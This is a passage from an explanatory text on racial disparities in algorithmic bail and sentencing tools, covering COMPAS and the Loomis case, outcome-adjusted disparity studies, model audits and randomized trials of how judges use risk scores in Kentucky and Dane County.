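Without a constraint, the model would jail slightly more Black people than the judges did. At the judges' overall jailing rate of 26.4 percent, these shares mean that judges jailed about 31 percent of Black defendants and the model would jail about 32 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues call the differences very small given the sampling variability in their data. The differences are small, but the paper's standard errors of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points for these shares suggest that they are not just chance.

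A court using a constrained version of the algorithm could keep the racial mix of the jail exactly as it was and lose almost none of the reduction in missed court dates. It could even release every racial group at the same rate and still keep more than nine-tenths of that reduction.

To meet a constraint, the simulation ranks Black, white and Hispanic defendants separately and stops jailing people from a group once it reaches that group's limit. The cut-off then differs by race, which is disparate treatment. The simulation therefore shows that better predictions make it possible to reduce racial disparities, but a court would have to use race to do so this way.

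### Gaps among people who would behave the same way

The racial mix of a jail does not show whether similar people got similar treatment. Arnold and Dobbie, who also studied borderline defendants in Miami and Philadelphia, worked with Peter Hull to measure this. They estimated the outcome-adjusted disparity for New York's judges and then for an algorithm working on the same cases.

Their formula combines two gaps, each of which is the white release rate minus the Black release rate:

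D = (gap among people who would stay out of trouble) × (1 − m) + (gap among people who would not) × m

Here D is the outcome-adjusted disparity, "trouble" means missing court or a new arrest before the case ends, and m is the share of all defendants who would get into trouble if released.

Nobody can sort jailed defendants into the two kinds, but the researchers showed that they needed only the average risk in each racial group to measure discrimination by the judges. If a "supremely lenient" judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show these averages directly. New York had no such judge, so the researchers extended the trend from its most lenient judges, as in the two-judge example. They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would get into trouble if released.

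In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found that judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Their most conservative estimate of the gap between defendants who would behave the same way if released was 4.2 points. About 87 percent of judges showed some disparity, and it was larger among stricter judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants. When the researchers also adjusted for criminal history and type of crime, the disparity shrank to 3.5 points. They think this adjustment hides part of the problem, for the same reason that adjusting for "furtive movements" hid part of the gap in frisks.

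Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the formula to a machine learning model like the one in the New York simulation. The model did not use race, ethnicity or gender, and it recommended releasing 73 percent of defendants, the same share the judges released. The researchers also tried a simpler model inspired by a widely used bail tool.

| Who decides | Raw gap in release rates | Outcome-adjusted disparity |
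|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Machine learning model | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |
| Simpler model | about 9.1 points | 6.7 points |

By this measure, the race-blind model discriminated nearly twice as much as the judges, who could see each defendant's race. Selective labels had only a modest effect on the result. Including only defendants whom judges released would have made the model's disparity 1.2 points smaller.

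The estimates also show that the model's disparity comes mainly from defendants who would get into trouble if released. Of all white defendants, 22.6 percent would both get a release recommendation and get into trouble, compared with 21.3 percent of all Black defendants. Dividing these figures by each group's average risk shows that the model would release about 65 percent of the white defendants who would get into trouble, but only 49 percent of such Black defendants. The formula then implies a gap of only about 1 to 3 points among people who would stay out of trouble, which Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

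Most of the disparity therefore comes from the model mistakenly freeing white defendants more often than Black ones, and much less of it comes from jailing harmless Black defendants. Because "trouble" includes new arrests, label bias could distort this comparison too. If the comparison is accurate, the wrong might seem milder than the one ProPublica described in Broward County.

### Why a better forecast can widen the gap

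A variant of the earlier example with two groups of 100 defendants shows how a model that predicts better than judges and ignores race can still have a larger disparity. Each defendant again has one of two levels of risk, this time a 20 percent or 60 percent chance of offending. The scores match these chances, and the court releases everyone with the lower score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
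| Score of 0.2, all released | 70 | 50 |
| Score of 0.6, all jailed | 30 | 50 |
| Would not offend | 68 | 60 |
| Released, among those who would not offend | 56 (82%) | 40 (67%) |
| Would offend | 32 | 40 |
| Released, among those who would offend | 14 (44%) | 10 (25%) |

The risk-adjusted disparity is again zero, yet group A does better among both people who would offend and people who would not. The formula gives an outcome-adjusted disparity of 17 points, out of a raw gap of 20.

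Suppose the court ignores the scores and releases 60 percent of each group at random. It releases as many people as before, and the disparity disappears, but 43 of those released would offend, compared with 24 when the court uses the scores. If a judge followed the scores in half the cases and decided the rest by the same lottery, the disparity would be about 8 points and about 34 of those released would offend.

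Neither a coin toss nor a perfect forecast would have a disparity. Real bail tools are far from perfect, and as predictions improve from a coin toss to a perfect forecast, the disparity can grow before it shrinks.

New York's judges, like the judge who sometimes tosses a coin, often jailed safer people while releasing riskier ones, and the test with the predicted judge suggested that much of what influenced their decisions was noise. Part of their smaller disparity may therefore come from inaccuracy rather than greater fairness. Arnold and colleagues found evidence of both racial bias and accurate statistical discrimination among the judges, but they also found that the judges had less precise information about Black defendants' risk, and that this imprecision reduced the disparity.

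The model's disparity is 7.9 points and the judges' is 4.2, which shows that ignoring race is not enough to close the gap. In both New York studies, the model without a constraint would have jailed more Black defendants than the judges did. But the larger disparity does not show that the model treats equally risky people less fairly. The model gives the same recommendation to everyone with the same score, so it can treat equally risky people unfairly only if the scores misstate one group's risk.

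A court could remove the disparity in the example by jailing all of group A's high-risk people and releasing about 17 of group B's, about 10 of whom would offend. Another approach is to correct the judges without using an algorithm. In a simulation by Arnold and colleagues, race-specific release quotas for the most discriminatory judges reduced the average disparity by 36 percent.

### Correcting the inputs

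Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, changed what goes into the model instead of adjusting the cut-off afterwards. They showed that an algorithm has an outcome-adjusted disparity when its inputs differ systematically between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way. Suppose that, among people who would stay out of trouble, Black defendants have one more past arrest on average than white defendants. A model that counts arrests will give these Black defendants higher scores, although they are no more likely to get into trouble.

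Their method measures such differences and removes them from the inputs. This requires knowing how inputs relate to behaviour among all defendants, including those in jail, which the researchers again estimated using the near-random assignment of New York's judges. The resulting algorithms had no outcome-adjusted disparity and predicted more accurately than conventional ones.

This is consistent with the two-score example, in which removing the disparity led to more offences, because the scores there were already correct. A conventional bail algorithm learns only from defendants whom judges released, and Arnold and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness in bail algorithms may therefore come from how their builders train them.

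The method does not remove label bias, so the algorithm may give equal treatment to people who only appear to behave alike. The correction may also count as disparate treatment, for example if a developer subtracts one arrest from every Black defendant's record but not from any white defendant's.

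## Whether opaque models hide discrimination

A correction like the one Arnold and colleagues made in New York requires access to a model's inputs and the records used to train it. The people a model scores usually have neither, so critics argue that it can discriminate for years before anyone notices.

### Secret, complex and undocumented models

People call a model opaque when its owner keeps the formula secret or when the formula is too complex for anyone to follow. A model can also be opaque because nobody wrote down how its builders chose the label and the past cases.

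COMPAS is secret but probably not complex. Kleinberg and colleagues published the label and inputs of the New York bail model, but nobody could follow all its decision trees by hand. The PSA is neither secret nor complex.

Undocumented choices can be a problem even when anyone can read the formula. Suppose a hospital gives patients three points for each emergency visit and one point for each prescription. Someone reading this rule can't tell whether its builders set the points to predict patients' illnesses or their medical bills. The same choice, in a real algorithm, caused the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

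### What Eric Loomis could not check

The best-known legal challenge to a secret score came from Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

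According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis could see his three COMPAS scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers, such as his 12 earlier arrests, but not how much each answer counted, because Northpointe treated that as a trade secret. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

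COMPAS also took gender into account. Loomis argued that it counted gender as a risk factor, while the state argued that it only compared each person with others of the same gender. The court never found out who was right, but it held that using gender made the scores more accurate and did not violate due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Loomis had not brought a claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause, which limits discrimination by the state.

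The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers on the form and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. But if the form had listed too many arrests, he could not have worked out how much the mistake changed his scores.

The court also limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must warn them that:

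- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
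- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Judges can do little with the warning about race because it doesn't show whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem." The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court refused Northpointe's offer of a brief about it, over her dissent.

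### Reconstructing COMPAS

ProPublica was able to find that COMPAS's errors differed by race without knowing how the model worked, because reporters needed only the scores and later arrests. But the model's secrecy made the cause harder to establish. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants even after adjusting for age, sex and criminal history, which suggested that some other characteristic was raising their scores.

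Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out the formula from the Broward County data. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × education and work + w × history of noncompliance

Each w stands for a weight that the guide does not give, and the weights may differ.

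If this equation is right, each extra year of age should have the same effect on the score. The researchers looked for people whose scores should reflect almost nothing except age, such as a 30-year-old arrested for the first time. On a graph of scores against age, these people should form a straight lower edge, but the edge was bent. Each year lowered the raw violence score by about 0.2 points up to age 22, and by less than 0.03 points after age 48.

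This matters for race because age and race are linked in the data. ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad age groups. If Black defendants within a group are younger on average, their scores will be higher because of age alone, and the analysis may wrongly attribute the difference to race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that adding race barely helped them predict the rest of each score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

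That conclusion is tentative because the researchers had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, and criminal history explained surprisingly little of the scores. Their result also doesn't change the error rates ProPublica found. A model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so the gap in error rates could arise without any hidden use of race.

The researchers also found people with long records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and earlier charges including robbery with a deadly weapon, but a violence score of 1 out of 10. Without the formula, outsiders can't tell whether such a score comes from a typing error, a missing record or the model working as intended.

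Such errors are more likely when a questionnaire is longer. If 1 percent of the answers on a 137-item COMPAS questionnaire are wrong, about three questionnaires in four will contain a mistake. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the 137 items measure people's needs and are not used in the risk scores. The violence score uses at most 26 of them, so at the same error rate a mistake would affect about one person in four. Equivant called it misleading to describe COMPAS as combining 137 questions to produce its risk ratings, but a study of a New Mexico jail published eight years later, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), still describes it that way.

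Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied to the reconstruction that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" for practitioners, and that every agency using the tool already had full access to its variables and scoring process. Rudin, Wang and Coker pointed out in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), that the informal description was an equation, and that the people being scored did not have the agencies' access. They acted on one criticism by counting arrests instead of charges, as Northpointe said COMPAS does, and found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the scores.

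The company could have settled much of this argument by publishing the formula. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2020 that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

### Are people more opaque?

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that human decision makers are harder to inspect than algorithms. A manager who rejects a Black applicant may say that another candidate had more experience. The manager may be lying or may be mistaken about the real reason. An auditor can run the same file through a model many times, changing one detail each time, but can't present the same applicant to the manager again as white, because the manager would remember the first application.

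*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a British medical school that used a program to select students in the 1980s. The school had based the program on its staff's past decisions, and the program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds. The staff had already been discriminating in the same way, but the pattern was harder to see because they judged one applicant at a time.

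In the Loomis case, the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The state supreme court relied on that statement, although nobody could test it. If a program had chosen the sentence, someone could have rerun it without the scores to check.

The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold machines to a double standard. Courts ask judges for reasons, not for an account of what happened in their brains, and those reasons may be rationalisations. Yet critics often want to know an algorithm's inner workings before they call it transparent. Zerilli and his colleagues thought the kind of explanation we accept from people should generally be enough for machines too.

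There are still good reasons to hold risk scores to a higher standard than judges. A mistake in one formula can affect defendants across a state, while a judge's mistake affects only the people who come before that judge. A company can also publish its formula, but judges can't fully describe how they think.

Using a secret score doesn't make a judge's reasoning clearer either. Law professor Brandon Garrett, commenting on the COMPAS reconstruction, noted that judges understand the score no better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues add that judges who don't know how many points a defendant gets for his age will struggle to decide how much a drug treatment programme should count in his favour.

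People aren't completely opaque either. Agan and Starr's study of paired job applications and the studies of bail judges found racial disparities in human decisions. But researchers need many cases to find such disparities, and they can't tell from these studies why a particular person was turned down for a job or jailed.

### How an audit works

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview from 500 white and 500 Black applicants. The model selects 150 white applicants (30 percent) and 90 Black applicants (18 percent), a gap of 12 percentage points.

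An auditor begins by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. If changing only an applicant's race changes the score, the model treats people differently by race. Usually the model does not use race, so the auditor tries other inputs and might find that a six-month break between jobs lowers the score sharply. If such breaks are more common among the Black applicants, this input is a proxy for race.

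The auditor then checks the label and learns that the model predicts managers' ratings. The managers gave Black employees lower ratings than white employees with the same sales. A model retrained to predict sales selects 140 white and 100 Black applicants, reducing the gap to 8 points.

Finally, the auditor compares alternative models. One uses a skills test instead of the job-break input, predicts sales as well as the original, and selects 135 white and 105 Black applicants. The gap is now 6 points, and the employer will find it hard to justify keeping the original model. The remaining gap may reflect real differences in preparation, possibly caused by discrimination elsewhere, or a flaw that the auditor missed.

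| Step | What the auditor needs | If the owner refuses access |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores and outcomes by race | Past scores, outcomes and each person's race | The auditor has to find public records, as ProPublica did |
| Change an input and rerun the model | A way to submit test cases, but not the formula itself | The auditor has to infer each input's effect from past scores, as Rudin and colleagues did |
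| Check the label | A record of what the model predicts, and a better measure to compare it with | A biased label may go unnoticed because the model predicts it accurately |
| Compare alternative models | The training data, including facts the builders left out | The auditor can't show that a fairer model would work as well |

Anyone can rerun a public checklist by hand. If the shoplifter in the bail example were 23 instead of 21, his PSA score for a new arrest would fall from 5 to 4.

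None of these steps requires a formula that a person can understand. An auditor can rerun a model made of a thousand decision trees as easily as a checklist, so complexity is a smaller obstacle than secrecy or missing records. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the bias in a commercial algorithm because they had patients' scores, costs and health records. Kleinberg and his co-authors' argument depends on rules that require builders to keep their data and document their choices, and without such rules a model may be no easier to inspect than a manager's decisions.

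### Simple models and their costs

Rudin and colleagues prefer that courts use models anyone can read. They cite studies on several datasets, including one from Broward County, in which short rules based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as complex machine learning. One such rule predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

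If the shoplifter's open case and old conviction count as two priors, this rule predicts that police will arrest him again. He can see that it would not predict this if he were 23. He can also see that, among 19-year-olds with no record, it flags men but not women. The researchers don't recommend using this rule, but they value that people can find its faults.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) that simplifying a model can create inequity. In their framework, a simple model gives the same score to people who differ in ways that matter, and unfavourable characteristics are more common in the disadvantaged group. They showed that for any such model, there is a more detailed one that is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. They also showed that simplifying a model gives decision makers a new reason to use group membership.

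A hypothetical court illustrates both results. It releases anyone whose estimated risk of missing court is below 35 percent. Among people who have missed a court date before, those who had a good excuse, such as being in hospital, are less likely to miss another.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Never missed court (20% risk) | 80 | 40 |
| Missed court with a good excuse (20% risk) | 15 | 30 |
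| Missed court without one (60% risk) | 5 | 30 |
| Released if the model ignores excuses | 80 | 40 |
| Released if the model considers excuses | 95 | 70 |
| Released if the model ignores excuses but uses group | 100 | 40 |

A model that doesn't use excuses gives everyone who missed court the average risk of 37.5 percent, so the court jails them all. If the model uses excuses, the court releases 45 more people, none of them riskier than those it already releases, and the gap between the groups falls from 40 points to 25.

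If the court doesn't know about excuses, it can predict better by using group membership. Among people who missed court, the average risk is 30 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, so the court releases only those from group A. This statistical discrimination widens the gap to 60 points. Once the court knows about excuses, group membership adds nothing to the prediction.

The proof assumes that the extra facts are accurate and that group membership predicts nothing once those facts are known. Biased arrest records could violate both assumptions. The proof also doesn't show that every complex model is fairer than every simple one. In New York, for example, the machine learning model had a larger racial gap in release rates than the simpler model.

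A checklist with one more line about excuses would still be easy to read, so the proof is a stronger argument against leaving out useful facts than against publishing a readable formula. How much accuracy a readable formula loses depends on the data. The studies that Rudin and colleagues cite found no loss, but in New York machine learning did better than logistic regression.

### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

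Discrimination by algorithms may also go unchallenged because people react less strongly to it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports six studies of hiring decisions that discriminated by sex, race or age. Participants included online volunteers, a sample designed to represent the British population, and Norwegian technology workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they were less likely to attribute the decision to prejudice. They were also more likely to endorse racial stereotypes after an algorithm had discriminated.

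There is less evidence that people expect algorithms to be fairer. Bigman and colleagues analysed a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 2,090 Americans read about a program that scores job applicants without human involvement. Of the 498 who would apply for such a job, 43 percent said the program would be fairer or less biased. Three-quarters of respondents would not apply, and fewer than 2 percent of them mentioned concerns about bias. Overall, only about one in ten respondents gave fairness as a reason to trust the program.

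Some people never learn that they have grounds to complain. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in 2019) describes a complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. The complainants' lawyer explained why it was hard to find people who could bring such a case: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

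### Disclosure and proof in late 2026

American law gives people no general right to see how a score works. The Loomis ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Katyal writes that courts too often defer to software and deny defendants access to its source code. Idaho passed a law in 2019 that opens pretrial risk tools to public inspection and stops their makers from using trade secrecy to withhold the details in court.

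Under Title VII, a worker may challenge an employer's whole decision process for disparate impact, rather than a particular practice, if the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis. An employer therefore can't defeat a claim just because nobody understands its model. But the worker still needs data on how other applicants fared, and may have to sue to get it.

The federal government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, which makes that evidence harder to obtain. The executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact. It can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit, so workers lose a way to get evidence when the commission drops a case.

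Some states and cities have their own rules. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, and employers must publish a summary of the results.

European law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that a claimant must first show that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group, and the organisation can then defend the practice with an objective justification. Showing a disproportionate effect is difficult for someone whose loan application was automatically rejected on a bank's website, because the applicant sees neither the reason nor how the bank treated other people.

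EU data protection law gives that applicant a stronger right to an explanation than Loomis had. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. But an explanation of one person's score won't show whether the bank rejects women or ethnic minorities more often.

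The EU's AI Act addresses this gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to document their data and check it for bias. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

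## What bail judges do when they are given a score

Inspecting a score can show how it rates people, but not how judges use it. A score can change what happens to a person only if it implies a different decision from the one the judge would have made without it, and the judge follows it.

### How a fair score can widen a gap

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 defendants, with the same mix of risks. Without a score, a judge releases 60 people from each group. A tool recommends releasing the same 60 and 20 more in each group, so the score can change the judge's decision only for those 20. The judge accepts most of the extra recommendations in group A but overrides (decides against) most of them in group B.

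| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without the score | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Tool recommends releasing | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Extra releases the judge accepts | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 | – |
| Released with the score | 75 | 65 | 10 |

The judge treated the groups alike before using the tool, and the tool treats them alike too. Nobody is worse off, but there is now a 10-point gap between the groups.

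The same final figures could also be an improvement. If the judge had released 70 people from group A and 50 from group B without the score, and then accepted half of the extra releases in each group, the final figures would again be 75 and 65, but the gap would have shrunk from 20 points to 10. We can't tell how a tool changed the gap without knowing how many people the judge released from each group without it.

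Uneven overrides don't prove discrimination either, because the judge may know something about the 15 people in group B that isn't in the file. Overrides can also reduce a tool's disparities. In New York, the race-blind model had a larger outcome-adjusted disparity than the judges, and a judge who overrode it mainly to release harmless Black defendants would have narrowed that gap.

### Volunteers who saw a score

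Experiments are the easiest way to see how people combine a score with their own judgement. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid 554 people recruited online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial, with more money for accurate estimates. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real felony defendants whom courts had released. The profiles included race and gender. Some participants also saw the forecast of a model that used age, type of offence and criminal record, but not race or gender.

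The forecasts lowered the false positive rate from 17.7 percent among participants who did not see them to 14.8 percent among those who did, when an estimate of 50 percent or more is counted as high risk. The model alone had a rate of 10.1 percent. The forecasts closed about 39 percent of the gap between participants and the model for Black defendants, and about the same share for white defendants.

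Green and Chen also measured how far a score pulled participants towards it:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

An influence of 0 means that participants ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than participants' own average estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. For example, if participants' own estimate of a defendant's risk was 40 percent and the score was 50 percent, they would raise their estimate to 46.8 percent for a Black defendant and 45.4 percent for a white defendant.

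Scores above participants' own estimates raised those estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference is small and could be due to chance, though it was statistically clearer when Green and Chen analysed each participant's estimates separately instead of averaging them for each defendant.

The researchers found a larger difference in how often participants departed from the score. Participants went above it in 30 percent of their estimates for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. However, these departures had no significant link to race once the researchers accounted for other facts. Participants went higher for people with longer records, a missed court date or a violent charge, all of which the score already reflected. Counting these facts twice hurt Black defendants more because they had longer records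 on average.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

The participants in that experiment weren't judges, and nobody went to jail because of their estimates. Kentucky provides evidence from real courts. The state has used risk scores in bail cases since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. A 2011 law required judges to consider a score in every case. The state also began recommending release without money bail for people at lower risk, but judges could still require money bail.

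Law professor Megan Stevenson studied what happened next. According to Green and Chen's summary of her results, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 percent of defendants, but the share released this way rose only to 35 percent before falling back towards its earlier level.

White defendants gained more from the change than Black defendants. But after accounting for different regional trends within the state, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention. Geography can create a gap. In a hypothetical state with two counties, judges in both release 20 percent of each race without money bail before the law. Afterwards, judges in one county raise the rate to 40 percent for everyone, and judges in the other change nothing.

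| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| County that raises its rate to 40% | 90 | 10 |
| County that stays at 20% | 50 | 50 |
| Released without money bail before the law | 28 of 140 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Released without money bail after it | 46 of 140 (33%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |

The state now has a gap of about 10 points, although every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

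In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright reports that Kentucky judges in whiter counties responded more to the new recommendation. Individual judges were also more likely to override it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Stevenson's result suggests that geography accounts for most of the wider gap. Stevenson and Albright could both be right, because an effect limited to moderate-risk defendants may be too small to show up in a statewide average. The overrides are still a concern, because a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same moderate score, before the same judge, had different chances of benefiting from it.

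Albright later asked why judges follow recommendations. A recommendation might improve a judge's forecasts, or it might protect the judge from blame if a released person commits a violent crime. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores, so a recommendation based on those scores should have told them little new. Albright compared cases just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changed, before and after the law. Judges became more likely to release people without money bail when the tool recommended it, which fits the blame explanation. If that explanation is right, the wording of a recommendation can affect who goes to jail even when the forecast stays the same.

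### The randomized trial in Dane County

Kentucky changed its rules for the whole state at once, so researchers had to separate the law's effect from everything else that was changing. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead ran the first randomized trial of a modern risk score in real bail hearings, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout contained the PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation from the county's own table.

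In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and often heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or criminal history. The judge chose mainly between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail. The early results cover only the first case for each of 1,891 people, which reduces the risk that seeing a score at someone's earlier hearing affected a later decision about them.

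*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge and the tool agreed.

| | Judge without the printout (943 cases) | Judge with the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Chose a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Chose cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

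Without the printout, the judge and the tool disagreed in 30 percent of cases, and only in those cases could the printout change the decision. The printout reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Some people got a harsher decision as a result and others a more lenient one, so the share facing cash bail stayed at about 25 percent.

Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences. Their counts give the share of each group who had to post cash bail.

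| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white arrestees | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| White arrestees | 23.4% | 25.0% |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |

The racial gap fell from 3.9 points to 1.3, but with so few cases a change of that size could easily be chance. The gap between men and women grew from about 5 points to 12. Imai and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, but it may be an example of a score that doesn't use a group trait widening a gap in the judge's decisions.

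### Better decisions, or just different ones

A judge who agrees more often with a tool isn't necessarily making better decisions. The selective labels problem makes this hard to check, but random assignment can help. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 people, and the same unknown number in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond to 55 of these harmless people without the score and 58 with it, then three fewer harmless people get cash bail with the score, however many there are in each half.

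Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning and found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, either overall or for white or non-white arrestees. They could only estimate a range for how well the tool would have done alone, because no case in the trial was decided by the tool.

The tool alone was harsher than the judge. Its recommendations would have required cash bail in 36 percent of cases, compared with the judge's 25 percent. In the published version of the study, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) conclude that the tool would have required cash bail from more people who would not have been arrested again. This was clear for non-white arrestees, for whom the tool also made more mistakes overall than the judge did, and it suggests that the judge's overrides were protecting many of them from unnecessary cash bail. The result for white arrestees was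 uncertain, but that doesn't prove that the tool's harshness differed by race.

Whether the judge was better than the tool depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, the results are inconclusive. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

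Part of the tool's harshness may have come from the county's table rather than the PSA scores, since a more lenient table would have recommended cash bail for fewer people with the same scores. The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide using the same facts. It too was harsher than the judge, but it is much weaker than the models available in 2026.

These analyses used only about 40 percent of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) covers all of them. The shoplifter in the bail example scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest. Among people in Dane County with that score, 58 percent got a signature bond when the judge had no printout and 45 percent when the judge had one. So for a man like him, the score made cash bail more likely.

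Yet the printout had no detectable effect, good or bad, on new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or the study's measures of racial fairness. This was disappointing because the county had looked into risk scores partly out of concern about racial disparities.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The type of bail may also have made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of people. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could not have prevented many arrests or missed court dates.

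### The judges whose overrides help

Averages can hide differences between judges. Economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined overrides judge by judge in a court that assigns cases almost at random. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 18 of those released get into trouble. If only 14 of the 70 defendants with the lowest scores would have gotten into trouble, the judge's overrides caused four extra cases.

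By this test, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. In the notation of the bail example, their overrides contained more U and less ε. This fits the New York evidence that judges mostly did harm when they departed from their habits, but it is also consistent with some judges learning something useful at the hearing.

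The Dane County result, in which the judge did better than the tool, is consistent with the findings of Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. They held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges chose whom to release. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it. A judge who ranks people less accurately than a tool can still demand cash bail unnecessarily less often by demanding it less often overall.

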